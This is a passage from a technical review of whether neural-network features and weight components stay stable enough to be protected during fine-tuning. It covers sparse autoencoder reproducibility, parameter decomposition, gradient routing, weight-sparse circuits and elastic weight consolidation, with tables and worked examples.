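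Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it's a loose standard for protection, because protecting one of the two directions leaves slightly more than half of the other's squared length unprotected.

The largest test of whether features reappear across random seeds used GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of one layer, using the same data in the same order. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that feature's direction was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at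 least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

By this standard, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The shares changed considerably with the type of autoencoder, although the network and layer were the same:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
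| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

The ReLU version is the most reproducible but rebuilds the activations least accurately. About 8% of the top-k version's features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the rebuilt activations damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

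As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the resulting features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a direction is worth protecting, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### Recurring subspaces

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but they were not just noise. The subspace they spanned in one autoencoder, meaning all the points that can be reached by combining their directions, closely matched the subspace they spanned in another.

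Suppose a concept takes up three dimensions, and one dictionary describes them with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second dictionary contains the direction (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), an equal mixture of the three. Its cosine similarity with each is only 0.577, so it has no match at the 0.7 threshold, although it lies within the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run. The other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many pairs of directions describe a plane equally well. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2.

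Protecting the whole subspace instead of its individual directions would leave much less room for GPT-2 to learn anything new. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the subspace's effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, and got 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions. A rule that protects subspaces would need a smaller subspace for each concept, which these results do not provide.

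### Different sizes and different data

Researchers also choose the number of features in a dictionary, and earlier work had found that broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues found more continuity when they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one, using one-to-one pairing and a threshold of 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist.

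Some of the features that did not persist mixed unrelated concepts. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while a 131,072-feature dictionary had separate features for these. Protecting the direction from the smaller dictionary would mean protecting the mixture.

Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Depending on which two collections were compared, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, usually gave no matches and never more than 15%. So the agreement is real and not just a result of the texts being similar, but in some comparisons nearly three quarters of the directions had no counterpart.

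The amount of data makes an even larger difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. They tested one top-k variant on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. By the strictest of the three measures of agreement, 2.2% of its features matched the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 28.9% did after 50 million.

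The autoencoder trained on 5 million activations already reconstructed them almost as well as the reference did. For two thirds of its features, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder also gave the same partner, but the paired directions were usually too far apart to count as a match. In a ReLU autoencoder, one such weakly aligned pair consisted of a feature for the word "average" and one for mathematical formatting. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary's individual directions are reproducible.

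### Do matched features do the same thing?

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so removing one would change the network's output differently from removing the other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has similar effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Li trained five autoencoders for each of three settings and paired their features one to one by decoder direction. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

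In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, so a lenient test does not explain the successes. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, even close matches could fail, as did 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7.

Li's formula for the difference between two features at the layer itself helps explain this:

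error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how similarly the two features are active across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r equals cρ. This minimum is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are active in exactly the same places.

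This calculation applies to the feature's own layer, but it correctly predicted the result at the network's output for about 99% of pairs. If language models behave similarly, a cosine of 0.7 is too low to guarantee that two features have the same effect, and the 52% figure for stable features in GPT-2 overstates how many are interchangeable.

Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other autoencoder. This barely helped. In the setting with the highest pass rate, successes rose from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. So even when two dictionaries cover much the same subspace, it may not be possible to rebuild one's features from the other's. However, Li's networks and autoencoders differ from those of Gerasimov and colleagues, and no one has run both tests on the same model.

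### Has the feature changed, or is the dictionary out of date?

Further training adds another difficulty, because a dictionary describes the network as it was when researchers trained the dictionary. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning turns it to (0.8, 0.6). The old dictionary still looks along (1, 0). It gives the feature a strength of 0.8 instead of 1 and leaves a squared error of 0.36. A new dictionary would find the feature at (0.8, 0.6), at full strength and with no error. The error of the old dictionary therefore has two parts:

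error of old dictionary = error after refitting + cost of using an outdated dictionary

In this example, all of the error comes from the outdated dictionary, and the network can still use the feature if its readout has rotated too.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured the change without separating the two parts. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on four tasks and compared the activations before and after. The comparison used both the raw activations and the feature strengths from a dictionary trained on the original model. The table gives the cosines between before and after:

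| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Dictionary, layer 7 | Dictionary, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning substantially changes what the activations mean, even though the raw activations stay largely the same. The raw change is not that small, though, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length. The dictionary can also exaggerate a change, because this type of autoencoder sets any score below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a feature whose score falls from 1.05 to 0.95 is recorded as zero.

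Chopra kept the dictionary frozen to ensure that any change in the feature strengths came from the model. But such a change could mean either that a feature was lost or that its direction only rotated. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries usually transfer between a base model and its chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning often leaves many directions usable.

Chopra also reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests disrupts early layers most, citing 30 features that switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But Chopra listed ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The dictionary cosines in the table fell much further at layer 22 than at layer 7.

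### Refitting the dictionary

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five rounds on text written by the previous round's model. Any further training changes a network, so to isolate the effect of the artificial text, they gave a control copy of each model the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth round, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

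The original dictionary fitted the models trained on artificial text increasingly poorly compared with the controls. In Gemma, the apparent damage was slight at layer 5 and large at layer 19. Gupte and colleagues then fine-tuned the dictionary separately for each model and round, which removed most of the difference in reconstruction. Much of what had looked like damage to the representation therefore came from using an outdated dictionary.

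In Pythia, some loss remained after refitting the dictionary. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from the features' activity. Classifiers that could use every feature did about as well as in the control, but those limited to the best one, two or five features got steadily worse over the rounds, even with the refitted dictionary. The information was still accessible but less concentrated in single features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after refitting.

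Protection could therefore preserve all the information about a concept and still lose the single feature that used to represent it. But refitting the dictionary can by itself spread information across more features. Gupte and colleagues show with a linear autoencoder that rotating the directions within a subspace divides a concept among more features without changing the reconstruction. The controls make such a random effect less likely, but each model had only one training run of each kind, so the result for Pythia may not be general.

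### Features during pretraining

Stecher and colleagues avoided using an outdated dictionary by training a new one at each of seven points in the pretraining of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between neighbouring points by their activity on the same 20,000 tokens, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5. Because they didn't match features by direction, they could follow a feature even if its direction changed.

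Broad features lasted much longer than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues ranked the features at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread over the text. Of the top quarter, 43% survived to the final step, 143,000, compared with only 0.6% of the bottom quarter.

They also identified 51 features that persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, the inputs that activated these features were largely settled, but their decoder directions were almost nothing like the final ones and kept turning for most of the remaining training. Removing all 51 features from the finished model raised its perplexity about 2.5-fold. Replacing their final decoder directions with those from step 1,000 did about as much damage.

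A feature can therefore keep responding to the same things while its direction changes, and the network can depend on the later direction rather than the earlier one. If the same happens in fine-tuning, a rule that pins a feature to its old direction could interfere with the readout instead of preserving it. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning turns directions while leaving activity patterns intact, but they have not tested this. Step 1,000 is so early in training that the model could barely predict text, so directions in a finished model may move much less.

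When Stecher and colleagues removed the 32 persistent features with the clearest meanings, the model's predictions hardly changed. Nearly all the damage came from removing the other 19, many of which responded to stray encoding characters, fragments of East Asian text or separators in web pages. Like super weights, these 19 seem to be general machinery, and nobody would think of protecting them as concepts.

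Some of the apparent turnover may come from the dictionaries. Each was trained on only about 256,000 activations, and Ghosh and colleagues found poor agreement between directions even with 5 million. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that narrow features vary most between seeds, so a feature that seems to disappear during training might only be missing from the next dictionary. With other seeds, the number of persistent features stayed within 12%, but they may not have been the same features.

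Which features survive also depends on how the weights are changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies models after some of their weights have been removed. In all three model families, rare features survived pruning much better than frequent ones, the reverse of the pattern in pretraining. The paper suggests that pruning is more likely to damage frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share. A list of features that survive one kind of change may therefore be a poor guide to which features need protection from another.

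Even the refusal direction has been hard to follow during fine-tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that recalculating it during training gave very unstable directions, which often failed the basic tests of causing refusal when added and preventing it when removed. The researchers instead calculated one direction before training and kept it fixed, which was enough to make their safety training more effective. But this success does not show that the original direction survived, because their method removes the direction at random during training so that the model learns to refuse without it.

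## Can the weights be divided into parts that each do one thing?

A single weight in an ordinary language model rarely has a role that anyone can describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by setting MLP weights to zero, one at a time, and recording where the model's predictions changed. A second language model then wrote short programs to predict those places, using rules such as "the token is a comma". A program passed if keeping the weight only in the predicted places undid at least 75% of the damage, and keeping it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On fresh text, programs passed for 1.5% of the weights sampled from a small model trained on simple stories and 0.4% of those sampled from Pythia-70M.

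The programs could only check nearby tokens, so the test misses weights with more abstract roles. The low scores may also come from dividing the network in the wrong way. A matrix can be split into many kinds of parts besides its individual numbers, and a part that involves thousands of weights might do only one thing.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

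W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every entry is the product of one number from u and one from v. The matrix adds u to the output in proportion to how far the input points along v. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out.

The second lemon network shows why this could help. Its neurons pass on yellowness + roundness and yellowness − roundness, so neither is a yellowness neuron. But its first weight matrix splits neatly in two (a semicolon separates the rows):

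(1, 1; 1, −1) = (1, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, −1)

The first piece responds only to yellowness and the second only to roundness. If a picture has a yellowness of 1 and no roundness, we can remove the second piece and the score is still 3. Splitting the matrix by neuron is less useful, because removing the second neuron's weights would lower the score to 2.

Many other sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method needs rules for choosing among them. Braun and colleagues proposed three. The pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Later versions also require that we can remove the unnecessary pieces in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.

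This extra rule excludes some misleading ways to split the weights. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look dispensable, but removing either one alone changes the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Someone could invent a separate piece for each training example that gives the right output for that example alone, then add one last piece to make the sum come out right. Each example would need only one piece, but the pieces would reveal nothing about how the network works. This split fails the extra rule because the output is wrong when some of the other pieces stay switched on.

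### From gradients to a worst-case search

The first version of the method, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the network's output. It then trains the pieces with the largest estimates to reproduce that output by themselves. The method recovered the known parts of three toy networks, including parts that extended over several layers. But each piece had as many numbers as the whole network, which would require far too much memory and computation for a large model.

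*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses cheaper rank-one pieces and tests them by random removal:

1. An auxiliary network predicts how necessary each piece is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present.
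3. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the network's output changes as little as possible, with a penalty that keeps the values of g low.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers.

Random removal can easily miss a rare combination that does a lot of damage. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search for the multipliers that change the output most, and trained the pieces to withstand those too. They call this adversarial parameter decomposition. They also added a penalty for pieces needed for many inputs, because two unrelated computations can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. In a comparison run without the search, predictions were noticeably worse when the unnecessary pieces were almost completely removed.

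### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They let it split the transformer's 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 had any real effect. The average token needed 205 of them.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. A lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

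| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces together reproduce the model almost perfectly. The few pieces selected for each token reproduce it noticeably less well, so they leave out some of what the model has learned.

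Many of the pieces have a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of "to be" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". To test this systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. They ran the same test on transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. The pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored cases where g was below 0.1.

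When the pieces replaced all four MLP layers at once, they also increased the loss less than ordinary transcoders with a similar number of active parts. Some of this advantage came from the training objective, since the pieces learn to reproduce the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders learn to imitate each layer separately. Transcoders trained on the final output could do better than the pieces, increasing the loss by about 0.23 compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

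But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. When the ones trained on the model's original activations instead received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders, the added loss rose to about 3. The pieces' added loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. This is an advantage for protection, which requires parts of the network's actual weights rather than a substitute that compensates for its own errors.

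The rule about removing pieces in any combination holds only approximately. A search for harmful combinations raised the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the predictions moved, to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. By then, removing supposedly unnecessary pieces had wrecked the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want more resistance to such searches than they achieved, but not complete resistance, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. A developer who protected only the pieces marked as necessary would be relying on changes to the others being harmless.

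### Would a second run find the same pieces?

The features of a sparse autoencoder often split into narrower ones when researchers allow more of them. Parameter decomposition seems to avoid this. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original limit, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the limit. Here they counted a piece as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, a different rule from the one behind the figure of 10,000.

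The pieces themselves can differ between runs even when their number is stable. Between runs with different random seeds, the average cosine between a piece's vector and its closest match was 0.48 for the output vector u and 0.52 for the input vector v. Ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer at a time, scored 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output scored 0.44.

The average cosine between matched whole pieces from different runs was 0.28. We should expect roughly 0.25, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their u vectors and their v vectors, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Untrained pieces scored only 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance. But at a cosine of 0.28, a rule that protects a piece found in one run leaves 92% of the squared length of its match in another run unprotected.

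Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. This need not be a problem for someone trying to understand the network, but it means that two developers could use the same method on the same model and protect mostly different directions. Both might succeed if each set of directions, as a whole, covers the same computation, but these results do not show that this happens.

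### Attention and editing

An attention layer contains several heads, which researchers often treat as single units. Each head collects information from its own selection of earlier tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that produced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, although one head in this model seemed to specialise in attending to the previous token. Removing one of these pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. Freezing only the specialised head would therefore leave part of this computation free to change.

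Other pieces have a large effect on a narrow behaviour. On one prompt, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing one MLP piece lowered this to 15.8%, removing another lowered it to 24.3%, and removing both lowered it to 4.6%. Much of the lost probability moved to other closing symbols, so the model still detected that something had to close.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited by hand a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output vector with one that promotes the letter "o", which made the model much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They then compared the edit's side effects with those of LoRA fine-tuning on the same task. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both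 less.

The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. The edit shows that a piece can control a specific behaviour, but at least five other pieces in the same matrix also respond to the start of emoticons, so protecting just one would probably not be enough to preserve the behaviour. The LoRA results also show that ordinary training can change the behaviour without anyone identifying the pieces first.

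### The missing test

No published study appears to have frozen pieces found by parameter decomposition and then fine-tuned the rest of the network. The decisive test would be to find the pieces that an ability depends on, freeze them while training the network on a new task, and check whether the ability survives better than it does when the same number of random pieces are frozen.

Protecting the pieces would leave plenty of room for learning. The 67-million-parameter model has about 28 million parameters outside its embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, so blocking movement along 10,000 directions would rule out only about 0.04% of the dimensions in that space. But this restriction might be too weak, as the lemon network shows. Suppose training cannot move the first matrix along the yellowness piece, (1, 0; 1, 0). It can still add (1, 0; −1, 0), which is at right angles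 to that piece because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A picture with a yellowness of 1 and no roundness now sends 2 to the first neuron and 0 to the second, so it scores 4 instead of 3. The old piece is still there, but the new one responds to the same input. A stronger rule would have to block every change that responds to yellowness.

The closest experiments use singular value decomposition, which also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but by a fixed mathematical rule that doesn't depend on what the pieces do for the network. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) keeps updates away from the leading singular directions and reports good retention in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, with no loss of accuracy on the new task. This result is encouraging for protection by direction, but it doesn't show whether the directions carry particular meanings. Freezing such pieces can also be difficult.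 When *Least but not Last* (2026) fine-tuned only some singular components, the supposedly frozen ones also changed because the trained ones rotated.

Scale is another obstacle, because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model far smaller than those developers fine-tune for everyday use. They list larger models as future work. They also suggest describing each fine-tuning update by the pieces it strengthens, weakens or alters, which would show whether training on a new task disturbs the pieces an old ability uses.

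### Choosing a place in advance

Developers can decide where a capability should go and train the network accordingly, instead of looking for the parts of a finished network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this by changing the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. For chosen examples, they block the gradients outside a designated region, so that learning from those examples happens mostly inside that region. The network still uses all its weights to compute the output.

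A simple test used a network trained to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. Training routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but for the other digits it produced nearly the same image every time.

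The method can also give a meaning to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to one coordinate in layers 6 to 18. Adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California. Related words that had not been routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with the coordinate. The researchers use the term "absorption" for the way a region attracts related knowledge.

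The separation was weaker in a larger model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general text more, by 1.94. After 32 steps of training on general text and up to 20 steps on two biology texts, the remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text. The neurons had stored some knowledge of biology that the model did not quickly relearn, but the rest of the model also depended on them.

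Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this dependence with a method called selective gradient masking. It treats training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as the target subject can change only the designated region.
- Some of the text labelled as general passes through the network with the region switched off, so that the other weights learn to work without it.
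- All remaining text trains the whole network normally, including any text about the target subject that the labels missed.

One study trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of general performance, deleting the reserved parts left the model with less biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data did. The method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same loss on general text.

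Some knowledge leaks out of the region when labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved a region for Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Although the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, after they deleted the region it was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters. It may keep falling in larger models, but they have not tested this.

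### Does the separation survive more training?

Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology region and then fine-tuned the whole model on a mixture of biology and other text. The model needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, while models trained without biology articles needed 325 to 350. When they instead used a method called RMU to suppress biology knowledge in an ordinary trained model, relearning took only 50 steps. The comparison suggests that deletion removed the knowledge, since a hidden copy elsewhere would have made relearning faster.

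This is good evidence about deleting knowledge of biology, but neither study reports trying to preserve it by freezing the region and training the other weights on something else. The design may make that difficult. Some general text trains the other weights with the region switched off, so they learn to work largely without it, whereas biology text always passes through the whole network, so the region learns to work with the weights outside it. Changing those weights could therefore damage the network's knowledge of biology even if the region stays the same.

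When Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking in the bilingual model and measured the gradients, Spanish text mostly affected the Spanish region, while English text affected it much less. Further training on English might therefore leave that region largely intact even without freezing. But the weights outside the region received gradients of similar size from both languages, so later training could still change the shared weights that Spanish depends on.

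### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the whole network easier to divide by setting most of its weights to zero, rather than choosing a place for each capability. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually keep fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 remains in their sparsest models.

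The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark, has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another identifies their type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

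Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test also gave better results for sparse models. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15% passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in ordinary models. In a neuron that responds to numbers, different incoming weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes, and most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still failed the test.

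The small circuits may not be the ones the models use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of the tasks tested, but the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 components and was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 components for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

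Drori also ran the search 100 times on a task that involves choosing between "him" and "her". Many of the resulting circuits failed on a type of sentence that the full model usually got right, so they must have used a different rule. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Commenting on the work, one of the developers of parameter decomposition suggests that a search that removes many components at once can choose ones whose effects cancel out. The developer proposes removing random or deliberately harmful combinations instead.

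Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark. This method could help researchers find features in ordinary models, but it does not identify which of those models' weights to freeze.

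Gao and colleagues report no experiment that fine-tunes a sparse model on a new task, so it is unclear whether its circuits would survive. Even the quotation-mark circuit is not isolated, because its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses only nine of them. If someone froze those nine and trained everything else, the other 32 could start to carry signals that interfere with the circuit. Ordinary fine-tuning could also turn zero weights into new connections, unless the developer kept them at zero.

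## How do methods decide which weights matter, and do old skills survive?

Most protection methods give every weight an importance score, which estimates how much an old task would suffer if that weight changed, and then limit changes to the weights that score highly. They do not look for parts of the network with a recognisable job. A high score means that the old task is sensitive to the weight, but showing that the weight carries a particular meaning requires further evidence.

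### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known scoring method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived from probability theory. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If a network learns task A and then task B, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

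The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second is the probability of each setting of the weights after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. Anyone who knew this term exactly could train on task B without keeping any data from task A.

Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it near θ*, the weights at the end of task A. If θ* is an optimum, the old loss has no slope there, and a small change Δ raises it like the side of a bowl:

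L_A(θ* + Δ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. EWC replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, which is close to H near a good optimum, and keeps only its diagonal. This leaves one number for each weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

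The average covers the old inputs x and, for each input, the answers y that the network might give, weighted by their probabilities. Training on task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value. The spring is stiffer for weights with high Fisher values, and λ sets the overall strength.

Suppose a network has two weights, its old optimum is (1, 1), and the Fisher values are 10 and 0.1. The new task's loss is half the squared distance to (3, 3), and λ is 1. For each weight, the slope of the total is (θᵢ − 3) + Fᵢ(θᵢ − 1), which is zero at θᵢ = (3 + Fᵢ)/(1 + Fᵢ). The first weight therefore barely moves, while the second goes most of the way to 3. The table compares this with no penalty and with a penalty that uses the average Fisher value, 5.05, for both weights:

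| Penalty | Final weights | New-task loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 0 | 20.2 |
| Equal | (1.33, 1.33) | 2.79 | 0.55 |
| EWC | (1.18, 2.82) | 1.67 | 0.33 |

EWC beats the equal penalty on both tasks because it leaves the network free to change weights that hardly affect the old task. But the example assumes that the Fisher values describe the old loss correctly.

### What Fisher information measures

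Fisher information is also closely related to the KL divergence between a network's old and new predictions. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) lists this among the main properties of the Fisher matrix. Let δ be a small change to the weights, g the vector of first derivatives of log p(y) with respect to the weights, and K the matrix of second derivatives.

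1. After the change, log p(y) is approximately its old value plus gᵀδ + ½δᵀKδ.
2. The KL divergence is the average fall in log p(y) when the answers y come from the original network, so it is about −average(gᵀδ + ½δᵀKδ).
3. The average of g is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must still add up to 1.
4. Differentiating that sum a second time shows that the average of K is −F, where F is the full Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ.

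This leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Suppose a model has one weight θ and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the Fisher value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raising θ by 0.4 should give a KL divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.02, and the exact figure is 0.0199. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same relation to score the weights of large pretrained models but omits the factor of one half, which doesn't change their ranking.

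The Fisher matrix measures how much the network's predictions respond to a small change in the weights, but not why they respond. A super weight, whose removal ruins every prediction, and a weight that stores a single fact could both matter to an old task, and we could not distinguish them by their scores alone.

### What weight-by-weight scores miss

The relation with KL divergence holds for the full matrix, but EWC keeps only the diagonal. Suppose the old loss depends only on the difference between the changes to two weights:

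rise in old loss = ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂)²

Raising both weights by 1 leaves the old task's loss unchanged, while raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 increases it by ½ × 2² = 2. The diagonal entries of H are both 1, so the penalty is ½(1 + 1) = 1 in both cases, which is too high for the harmless change and too low for the damaging one. Preserving performance on the old task requires keeping the difference between the weights the same, and that difference is a direction in parameter space that involves both weights.

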